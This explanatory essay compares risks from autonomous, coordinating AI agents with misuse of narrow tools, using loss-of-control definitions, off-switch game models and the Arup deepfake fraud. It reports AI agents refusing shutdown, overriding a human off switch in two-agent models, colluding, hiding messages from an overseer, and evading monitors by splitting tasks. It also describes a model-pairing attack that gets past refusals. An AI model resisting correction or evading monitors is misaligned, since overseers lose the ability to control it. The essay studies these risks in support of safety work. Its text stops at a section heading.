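# How the risk from organised, autonomous AI systems differs from the misuse of narrow tools

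## What separates a misused tool from a system out of control

Researchers call it misuse when a person deliberately uses artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm. An AI system can also do harm by acting in a way that nobody wanted. In the worst case, which researchers call loss of control, it goes on acting after people have tried to stop it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, raised the worry that machines could escape their makers in the mid-twentieth century, before the technology existed. Loss of control now appears in AI companies' safety policies and in legislation, though people who write about it still disagree over what the term covers.

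### Tools, agents and groups of agents

A narrow tool is software that does one kind of task when a person runs it and does nothing between uses. With a program that clones voices from recordings, for example, someone has to pick the voice, write the words and place the call. The program may be very sophisticated, but it is still narrow because every use begins and ends with a human decision.

An AI agent, by contrast, is built around a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to take in text and produce more of it. A language model can only produce text by itself, so developers make an agent by connecting the model to software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and running it in a loop. The model receives a task and writes an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result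 to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another action, and so on, until it marks the task as finished or something stops the loop. A developer can require human approval at any step. A system's autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its own steps without such approval.

One of the tools can start another agent. The model writes an instruction ("search these forty files for the customer's address"), the software launches a new agent with that instruction as its task, and the new agent's answer returns to the original agent's loop as another tool result. Agents that communicate or divide work form an agent group, which many writers call a swarm or a collective. A group doesn't need a leader to coordinate. If several agents can read and write the same file, each can adjust its actions to what the others have left there, and this mutual adjustment is coordination whether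 or not a person arranged it.

Two further terms describe how such systems can behave in ways people did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, calls a system misaligned when its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The term does not imply malice. In one of the report's examples, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

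Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent scored on whether it passes a set of tests can rewrite the tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar result, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

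Misalignment, which concerns what a system pursues, is easily confused with loss of control, which concerns what people can still do about it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable, but that developers may also keep a misaligned system under control if their safety measures are good enough.

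### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In an accident, a system fails or makes a foolish mistake without anyone intending harm, and people stop it and clean up. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. This harmed the company, but nobody had to struggle with the agent to regain control.

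The most widely used definition of loss of control is the Safety Report's. It covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems able to do many kinds of task) "operate outside of anyone's control", and in which people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The previous edition, from 2025, used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which Stix and colleagues criticised for leaving unclear whether a situation counted if recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 wording includes such situations.

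Bengio and colleagues name three things that would all have to be present.

- Capability. The system would need to be able to undermine control, for instance by hiding what it does, planning over long stretches and frustrating attempts to shut it down.
- A propensity to use that capability harmfully. Misalignment is the usual explanation, though a person could also instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or from a belief that AI ought to be free.
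- A setting that permits it. Here the report looks at how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap, because a system may be acting on deliberate instructions. Someone may start a system for a criminal purpose and then find that neither they nor anyone else can control it. Loss of control also overlaps with accidents. The Safety Report classifies it as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes "adversarial" loss of control, where a system works against its overseers, from "accidental" loss of control, which does not require a hostile system. In one accidental case, many AI systems enter a rapid automated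 contest for resources and drain an energy supply or a financial market before people can intervene. Gruetzemacher counts such an accident as loss of control because of the cost of regaining control.

All of this concerns what the literature calls active loss of control, or something close to it. People can also lose control passively, without any system resisting them, by handing over so many decisions to systems so fast or opaque that supervision becomes a formality. A House of Lords Library briefing for members of the British parliament lists excessive trust in automated decisions and competitive pressure among the possible causes.

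### Schemes that grade loss of control

A definition that covers only catastrophes is of little use for describing an event that was alarming and then ended. Two organisations have therefore proposed scales, but the scales measure different things.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. They ranked these 12 by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way). Interrupting the harm includes both preventing further unwanted actions by the system and halting any process it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes from falling, which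 doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up.

This gives three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios count as bounded and four as strict. Bounded loss of control starts at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national threats, adjusted for inflation.

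The vocabulary is useful, but the measurements behind it are weak. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both scales. An event that ended within an hour would therefore land at the same point on their chart as an equally costly one that lasted for months. The $1.4 billion line does not come from the scenarios either, since the least costly of the 12 would cost around $30 billion. They also infer from the lack of small scenarios in the literature that small episodes are not really loss of control. But that lack may have more to do with the genre than with the concept, because people who write scenarios about runaway AI tend to write about disasters and would be unlikely to write one about a deleted database.

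The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, took its method from intelligence agencies, which agree in advance on the signs of an approaching threat and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven such signs: scheming (secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply), manipulation of people, deception, behaviour that preserves the system from shutdown or correction, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. Above a baseline of 0, at which nobody has observed any of them, the authors set five levels:

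- Level 1: the signs appear only in research and controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings converge on the same sign.
- Level 3: many incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, two or more signs occur together, or the behaviour grows more frequent or more sophisticated.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more signs converge in a single case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm has occurred.
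- Level 5: the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures fail, and harm occurs at scale.

A line on the institute's chart marks the point beyond which people could restore a system to a safe state only by destructive measures, and most of the chart's levels come before that line. The levels measure how far the warning signs have spread and how they combine, whereas Apollo's degrees measure how bad one event was. Suppose an agent in ordinary commercial use deceives its operator once, and the operator finds out and switches it off. This is at most a deviation on Apollo's scale, which doesn't count as loss of control, but it is enough for Level 2 on the institute's.

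METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps an even finer-grained list of real cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR scores each case on overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and on the steps the agent took to avoid detection. A case can score highly on both without having caused any financial loss.

### What it means to be in control

The scales rely on a shared understanding of what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway.

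Being in control then requires four things. Someone must be able to set and revise goals. There must be a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening. The available means must be sufficient to handle the disturbances that arise, and the goals of the various parts must be compatible enough. A person or institution can lose control if any of these fails, even if no machine gains it. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence can lose control of its proceedings without any AI system taking charge of the court.

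Control also depends on who holds it and at what level. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery driver who steals the truck is in control of it, but the company is not. Asking who has lost control, and of what, is more precise than asking whether control has been lost in the abstract. But the resulting definition is broad. A firm that loses money to a caller with a cloned voice has lost control of its money in this sense, even though the caller had full control of the software throughout. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. A definition that includes fraud victims cannot by itself separate misuse from a runaway system.

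Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, come at the matter from the side of measurement. They borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct needs a motive, a capability and weak supervision, and they translate it into three factors for AI: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They divide the factors into 13 aspects and measure these with 29 tests. Then they multiply the three factor scores together,

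score = motive × capability × evasion,

so that a system with great capability but almost no misaligned motive scores near zero. Adding the factors would have hidden this. Compared with the Safety Report's three ingredients, the framework puts less weight on the setting and more on whether a system can slip past the people or programs that watch it.

To see whether the score predicts failures, the team staged 400 test cases in contained simulations, some involving several AI systems that cooperate to get round a restriction none could easily overcome alone. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. Across 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. For individual models in individual scenarios, it was 0.57. The result shows that low-effort tests of the parts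 can forecast staged failures of the whole. It is weaker evidence about real loss of control, because the researchers built each scenario by combining one aspect from each factor, so some agreement was to be expected.

### Whether a brief episode counts

The sharpest disagreement among all these works concerns an episode that someone ends quickly and at little cost.

| Source | What has to happen | Does a brief, reversible episode count? |
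|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | AI operates outside anyone's control; recovery is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Severe harm that is hard or impossible to contain | No, it is a deviation |
| Huang and colleagues | AI operates durably beyond effective control, with irreversible consequences | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes | Only as a warning sign |
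| Uuk and colleagues | Developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system | It can |
| Chin and colleagues | Someone can no longer set goals and reliably achieve them | It can, for that person and that goal |

Safety engineering offers a still broader definition of loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method from industries such as aviation, in which engineers first state the limits within which a system is safe. Control is lost whenever the system leaves those limits, however briefly. On that view, every accident of this kind is a loss of control, and the interesting question is which part of the arrangement failed.

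There are practical arguments for both strict and loose definitions. Stix and colleagues fear that a loose definition will lead people to raise the alarm over every misbehaving agent, until nobody takes the phrase seriously. They also note that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, read literally, would already cover a model that cheats on a test. But a strict definition may not be met until it is too late to do much. Huang and colleagues make this point, although their definition is strict. Stix and colleagues also allow that some deviations may be early signs of something worse, and that the moment when control is lost may be hard to identify.

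Much of the disagreement would disappear if writers used "loss of control" on its own only in the Safety Report's strict sense and added a qualifier, such as "brief" or "contained", for lesser cases. This would keep attention on small incidents, which is necessary for learning from them, without treating a deleted database and a permanent takeover as the same kind of event.

### Four questions to ask of any case

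Neither scale, though, records where an event came from, which is what distinguishes misuse from a system out of control. The missing information is who set the goal, who chose the steps, who arranged any cooperation between systems or people, and who could stop the event and how soon.

In a cloned-voice scam, people are in control throughout. A fraudster wants the money, plans the call and recruits any accomplices, and the calls end when the fraudster stops making them. At the other extreme, a group of agents might drift from its assigned task to a goal that no person gave it, work out a method, divide the labour and carry on after its operators have tried to intervene. Most real cases fall between the two. A criminal may set the goal but leave every step to an agent, which is still misuse, though carried out in a less familiar way. If the criminal then cannot stop the agent, and nobody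 else can recover control except at extreme cost, the case is both misuse and loss of control.

The size of the harm is a poor way to tell a misused tool from a system out of control. One person with a narrow tool can steal a fortune, while an agent that has escaped its restrictions may do nothing worse than fill a disk. The harm also depends heavily on where the system is running. The same unwanted command does little damage in a hobbyist's folder but could be disastrous in a hospital's records, even though the agent behaves identically and its behaviour is equally strong evidence about how well people control it. The damage should determine how urgently people respond, but it doesn't reliably indicate what kind of response would work. Arresting a fraudster ends the fraud, but there may be nobody to arrest when agents came up with the goal and the plan themselves.

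The question about stopping needs the most care. It resembles Apollo's persistence, but it is about whether a particular person with particular means could stop the system, as Chin and colleagues would insist. An operator with an off switch cannot use it without knowing that something is wrong, so the time to stop has to be measured from the first unwanted action and include the time it takes anyone to notice. The fact that an episode ended also does not prove that somebody could have ended it, because agents sometimes stop when they have finished.

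## The argument that autonomy and coordination change the risk

Asking who chose the steps and who arranged the cooperation is useful only if the answers affect how dangerous a system is. The argument that they do has five premises, which writers in several fields have put forward at different times.

1. An agent that chooses its own steps can cause harm that no person intended.
2. A group of agents can do things that none of its members can do.
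3. A group can be unsafe even if each member is safe by itself.
4. Copies of the same system tend to fail together.
5. When AI systems run other AI systems, people have fewer points at which to intervene.

If all five premises hold, a disaster could begin without a wrongdoer, and tests of single systems would give little warning of its size. But some of the premises can be true when others are false. The first can be true of an agent working alone, and copies that have never exchanged a message can still fail at the same time.

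### Harm that no person intended

Suppose a manager tells an agent to cut the company's cloud-computing bill. The agent finds that backups make up a third of the cost and deletes them, which serves the goal as the manager stated it. With a narrow tool, a person would have had to decide to delete the backups. Here the manager chose only the goal, and an agent can reach a goal in far more ways than anyone will think to rule out.

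This version of the first premise needs only a careless instruction, while an older and more ambitious version covers nearly every goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to adopt certain subgoals whatever their main objective, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any task, and a system can't finish its task once someone has switched it off. As Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) put it in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument assumes that the system plans ahead, takes account of shutdown in its plans and can do something to prevent it, but not that it fears death.

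Whether such a system would resist shutdown also depends on how certain it is about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models an agent that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the agent gives its action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a person who knows which case is real will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the agent does best by leaving the person able to switch it off.

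If the person chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls below 2 once the person errs more than 40% of the time. An agent that is certain its action is worth 10 has nothing to learn from the person, so any chance of a mistaken veto makes waiting worse than acting.

The result can fail in other ways. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights a case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had flagged themselves, in which an agent with another source of the same information may do better to disable the switch and learn what it needs before deciding. In Garber and colleagues' model, the agent knows things that the person doesn't, and it sometimes does best to avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational.

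The first premise therefore holds as a claim about what can happen. The older version is strongest for agents that are confident about their goals and weaker for agents that treat human correction as information. It is less clear how far either applies to language models, which developers don't build to maximise an explicit payoff. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents refused to shut down so that they could complete a task, sometimes despite explicit instructions to the contrary.

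### What a group can do that its members cannot

The main source for the other premises is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025). It excludes any risk that a single system could pose in essentially the same way. One of its simplest illustrations is that termites can build a mound as a colony but not alone.

Combining AI systems could get around the safeguards that make each one safe on its own. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues paired a highly capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that refuses less often. An attacker can give the strong model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a malicious job and the weak model the easy but plainly harmful parts. When the researchers asked for code with security holes, single models succeeded less than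 3% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus paired with a version of Llama 2 stripped of its safeguards succeeded 43% of the time.

Testing either model alone would have missed this. But the attacker arranged the cooperation, so the experiment demonstrates misuse. It doesn't show that agents would combine this way unprompted.

A more contentious form of the premise is that a group can have goals that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a system only when that helps to predict its behaviour. They imagine a set of moderation programs on a social network. Each program only raises engagement or filters out unwanted posts, but together they push users' political views steadily in one direction. An observer might predict the group's effects best by treating it as if it had a political aim. Hammond and colleagues call this speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no case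 in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent that posed an obvious risk.

One possible example by August 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents that referred to themselves as a swarm. Anderson (2026) discusses the attack in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* and expects such groups to have more ambitious goals than the agents they are drawn from. This is because an agent with a modest goal can usually manage alone, so those that get stuck and seek help will more often have large goals. Groups that survive attempts to break them up will also tend to be the persistent ones. Anderson acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack sought nothing more ambitious than the answers to their own test.

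There is also evidence that a group of agents may only be a way to use more computing power at once. Anderson cites results from the AI company Anthropic in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents did for the same amount of text processed. Coordination seems to add little to a search that divides neatly into parts. It could matter more in a real attack, where agents working in parallel get more done before the defenders respond and one agent may discover something another needs.

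### Why safe members do not guarantee a safe group

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups into three kinds.

- Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but choose incompatible ways of getting it. In one of their experiments, two models had to make way for emergency vehicles. When both were general-purpose models, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After the researchers trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left, they failed in 31 of 40.
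- Conflict covers any case in which agents with different goals end up with an outcome that all of them could have improved on. Each agent may be serving its own user faithfully, just as two loyal lawyers can run up ruinous costs for both of their clients.
- Collusion is cooperation that people did not want. It is a particular problem for safety methods in which one AI system checks another, because the method stops working if the checker cooperates with the system it is supposed to check.

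Miscoordination may become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents are already pursuing their goals competently.

The clearest demonstration of the third premise is mathematical. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. Agrawal and colleagues extended the off-switch game to two agents and asked whether two agents that are each corrigible are also corrigible as a pair.

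An earlier version of the paper has a simple example. Two countries each run an AI system that watches for cyberattacks, and both systems detect the same emergency. Each can act at once, wait for its government's approval or switch itself off. Agrawal and colleagues give the first system, A, these payoffs, and B's are the mirror image:

| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
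| A waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| A switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B is off, A prefers to wait, since waiting yields 5 and acting yields 4. A is therefore corrigible by itself. A also prefers to wait if B waits. But if A expects B to act, waiting yields 2 and acting yields 3, so A acts. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which neither system gains by changing its choice alone. Either both systems wait and get 6 each, or both bypass their governments and get 3 each, only because each expects the other to do so.

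The main example in the published paper removes the rivalry that might explain the case of the two countries. Two agents work for the same firm under the same marketing manager, and each controls one advertising campaign. They share the true payoff, but their estimates of it differ. Each expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is quite uncertain about both (a standard deviation of 1). The manager knows the true figures but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%.

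When the second agent is off, the first expects 0.49 from asking the manager and 0.48 from launching without permission, so it asks. The same is true of the second agent when the first is off. But if the second agent is going to launch regardless, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from asking, so it launches. Its own good campaign will dilute the bad one, whereas if it asks, the manager might refuse and leave only the campaign that it thinks will lose money. By similar reasoning, if the first agent is going to launch, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking, so it launches too.

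It is not stable for both agents to ask either, because the first could raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, and the second would then do better to launch as well. The only stable outcome is for both to override the manager's switch, although either agent would have respected it if acting alone.

A margin of 0.49 to 0.48 looks suspiciously thin, but the result doesn't depend on it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, when its uncertainty follows a bell curve, a single agent defers as long as

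|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β,

where μ is the value it expects from acting, σ is its uncertainty and β measures how erratically the person chooses. In the advertising case, σ and β are both 1, so each agent defers alone if its estimate lies within 0.5 of zero. Applying the same formula to the difference that each campaign makes once the other is running gives a tighter limit. An outcome in which both agents launch becomes stable as soon as their estimates pass 0.3 in either direction. There is a wide band in which each agent would pass a test alone and the pair could still fail.

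If the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values, corrigible agents always make a corrigible group, however many there are. Even a small departure from this condition can stop an agent from deferring. For example, if there is a fixed bonus of 0.15 when both agents act, an agent that expects the other to act and whose estimate was 0.4 now has an effective estimate of 0.55. This is outside the limit, so the agent will no longer defer.

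The model has only two agents, which choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and never revise their beliefs. Letting them talk might help them agree to wait. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already found particular cases in which uncertainty does make a group corrigible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design that ranks deferring to people and keeping the off switch available strictly above succeeding at the task. Nayebi's proof extends to agents that start other agents and allows for small errors in what they have learned.

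These results show that developers might be able to build safe groups on purpose. But developers still can't assume that testing each member is enough, because Agrawal and colleagues have given several counterexamples. How often real groups fail in this way is unknown.

### When copies fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the failures are independent, the company should expect about 10 to misbehave each day, give or take 3. If the failures instead have a single shared cause, such as a flaw in the underlying model that a particular document triggers, the agents all misbehave together or not at all. The average is still 10 a day, but on about 99 days out of 100 none misbehave, and on the other day all 1,000 do.

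| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number misbehaving | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one misbehaves | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance that more than 50 misbehave | less than one in a billion billion | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 misbehave | effectively zero | 1% |

A company that could cope with 50 rogue agents could handle the independent failures, but failures with a shared cause would be a serious problem. They would also come with less warning. Independent failures occur every day, so staff learn to recognise them and practise dealing with them. With a shared cause, the company could easily go two months without an incident and conclude that its agents were safe.

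Real agents fall somewhere between the two cases. If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√( *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ).

This is about 3 when the correlation ρ is 0 and about 32 when ρ is only 0.1, so in a large group even a weak common influence matters more than all the individual variation.

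The same arithmetic applies to supervision. Suppose a monitoring model misses 5% of misbehaviour. If its errors are independent of the agent's, an agent that misbehaves 1% of the time will do so undetected 0.05% of the time. If whatever causes the agent to misbehave also causes the monitor to miss it, the figure is 1%, twenty times higher. This is why Anderson recommends that the monitor be a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family.

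There are good reasons to expect agents' failures to be somewhat correlated. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of models to power most agents, because the most capable models are so expensive to train, and those models' training data overlaps heavily. A fault can also spread from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image compromised a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, as happens when the number of infected agents multiplies at each step.

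A fault can also spread between agents that have no contact with each other, if they all work in the same place. Anderson gives the example of a code repository that an entire AI company shares, where one unfortunate piece of text could affect every agent that reads it. None of those agents would need a secret long-term plan, so evidence that a model has no such plan does not rule out this kind of failure.

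However, copies of a model working on different tasks read different text, and the same instruction doesn't always produce the same action. Anderson also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is easy to prevent for now. Because the copies are uniform, a developer who finds the flaw can repair them all at once. The premise describes a real tendency, but the size of the danger depends on ρ, and nobody has a good estimate of ρ for real agents.

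### Fewer points at which to intervene

An employee who uses narrow tools to do a job with twenty parts has twenty chances to notice that something is wrong. If the employee instead gives the job to an agent that divides it among twenty others, the employee may have only one. Those agents may not notice either, because each receives only a fragment of the job. A hacking group exploited this in 2025 by breaking an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, and Anderson notes that monitoring that examines each agent's record separately fails against this method.

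Long chains of delegation also distort the information passed along them. Hammond and colleagues had a model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each round asked it factual questions about the originals. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An instruction passed through eight agents may be distorted in a similar way, and a person who reads only the first version and the final result would struggle to tell where it changed.

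Companies have a motive to remove the remaining checks, since waiting for approval slows agents down. Requiring human approval may not help much anyway. Hammond and colleagues point to research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Someone who approves 500 requests a day has little control over most of them.

Still, this premise depends on how people choose to organise their systems, and they can choose differently. Stock exchanges run faster than any human trader can follow, but automatic circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too sharply. A strict hierarchy may be easier to stop than a crowd of separate tools, because shutting down the agent at the top prevents it from starting more agents. The premise is most convincing for groups with no lead agent, in which agents respond to one another, and for organisations that have handed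 over so much work that stopping would be ruinous.

### Whether AI can stay within bounds

In 2019 the technologist Eric Drexler proposed organising AI as many specialised services, each with a bounded task, instead of as general agents with goals of their own. In 2022 he argued that people could prevent such systems from colluding by making them different from one another and restricting how they communicate. For example, one system could propose an improvement, another could search it for flaws, and a third could test it. A deception would then require all three to cooperate, which would be hard to sustain if they had different training and objectives.

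Hammond and colleagues reply that several narrow services can combine into a system with broader abilities. One program that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals could together design dangerous compounds. They also note that there has been little testing of whether safety schemes of this type resist collusion. In one study they describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing, although nobody had trained it to do so. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time.

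The third and fourth premises are a further difficulty because they don't involve collusion. The two advertising agents never exchanged a message, and copies that fail because of a shared flaw don't communicate either. The diversity Drexler proposes would help against shared flaws, but it goes against the economics of an industry in which a few models power most products. His proposal is perhaps best understood as a list of conditions that would make groups of AI systems much safer, though the industry isn't currently meeting them.

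Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt this argument. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly and under human direction. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, quotes them at length. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep controlling, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect this control to become a growing part of people's jobs. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They also warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary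 technology.

Their best argument is that organisations give a system power over important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, and a system that takes instructions too literally will fail at that earlier stage. They add that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that armed forces and businesses are already giving AI access to consequential work, and that companies in a race may accept errors in order to move faster.

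A deeper problem is that such trials can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence than it would be for a lift or a drug. The off-switch result shows that a system can pass a trial alone and still fail when another system is present. And if failures share a rare cause, a long record of success on unimportant tasks is little evidence of how systems will behave when that cause appears. The filter is still useful because it will catch clumsy systems, which may be the majority, but it is least reliable against the failures that the five premises describe.

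Under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, a risk becomes less speculative as observations come in. In two of the three incidents Anderson reviews, AI agents were observed coordinating in ways nobody had authorised. These incidents don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, but it is no longer reasonable to treat unauthorised coordination as hypothetical.

One can also accept much of the argument and still hold that autonomy matters mainly because it makes misuse worse. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who use AI for their own ends, including terrorists, those who would undermine democracy and, most commonly, businesses whose practices deepen inequality. Their critic agrees in part, and names engineered pathogens as the most concrete catastrophic risk, one that requires no autonomous AI. Misuse can also lead to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety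 Research Priorities* (2026) mentions the possibility that someone might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. In 2023 an anonymous developer tried something similar with a program called ChaosGPT, which was given the goal of destroying humanity. It posted a hostile message on Twitter and did no real damage.

Most of the harm from AI agents in the next few years may well begin with a malicious person. That would be a reason to spend more on preventing misuse, but it wouldn't make the five premises false, because a criminal's agents can also fail together or misread one another.

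### How far experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control are uncertain. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack, they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of it, and they found too little evidence to tell whether those systems' abilities and tendencies would grow into such a risk. The people who worked on their report also disagree. Kapoor belonged to its writing group, and Narayanan and Stuart Russell were senior advisers. Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, has long argued that control over advanced AI is an unsolved problem.

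Tests could settle some of the disagreement, such as how readily agents resist shutdown or copy themselves to other machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists recent experiments on both and recommends tracking such abilities as early signs. Better tests of single systems would help less with the third and fourth premises, which concern what happens when many systems run side by side.

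Uuk and colleagues examined how well existing studies measure what they set out to measure. In October 2026 they concluded that loss of control was "not implausible" but that the evidence for it was weak. They attributed the weak evidence to immature tests and cautioned against taking it as a sign that the risk is low.

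## Narrow tools in a fraud, a market crash and petrol pricing

Narrow tools can do harm even when nobody misuses them, so harm that nobody chose doesn't necessarily come from the autonomy of AI agents. In one of the three cases in this section, criminals used video-faking software to steal from a company. In the other two, businesses ran trading and pricing programs for ordinary commercial reasons, and the harm came largely from how the programs reacted to one another.

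### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee had doubts, Fortune (2024) reported, but set them aside and joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the employee was the only real participant. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, the employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts over a week.

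The software had a small part in this fraud. A deepfake is an AI-generated imitation of a person's face or voice, and the police believe the fraudsters made theirs from videos of the finance chief that anyone could download. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* (2024), a written answer to a legislator, explains that they recorded the whole meeting in advance, so they didn't need the deepfake program during the call. Because a recording can't answer questions, a fraudster ended the call on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message. People chose the victim, invented the secret transaction, arranged the bank accounts and decided when to end the call.

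Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), because the fraudsters had deceived a person without breaking into any of the firm's systems. Out of curiosity, Greig later tried to make a live deepfake with open-source software. The result took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing, but he was surprised by how much an amateur could do in that time.

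This is a simple case of misuse, and ordinary precautions and arrests work against it. The Hong Kong police advise people to ask a video caller to turn their head, or to check a payment request by telephone. In August 2023 the same force arrested nine people suspected of using a face-swapping program to apply for loans in other people's names. Nobody has publicly identified the Arup fraudsters, and the investigation was still open in late 2025, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deepfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

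### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

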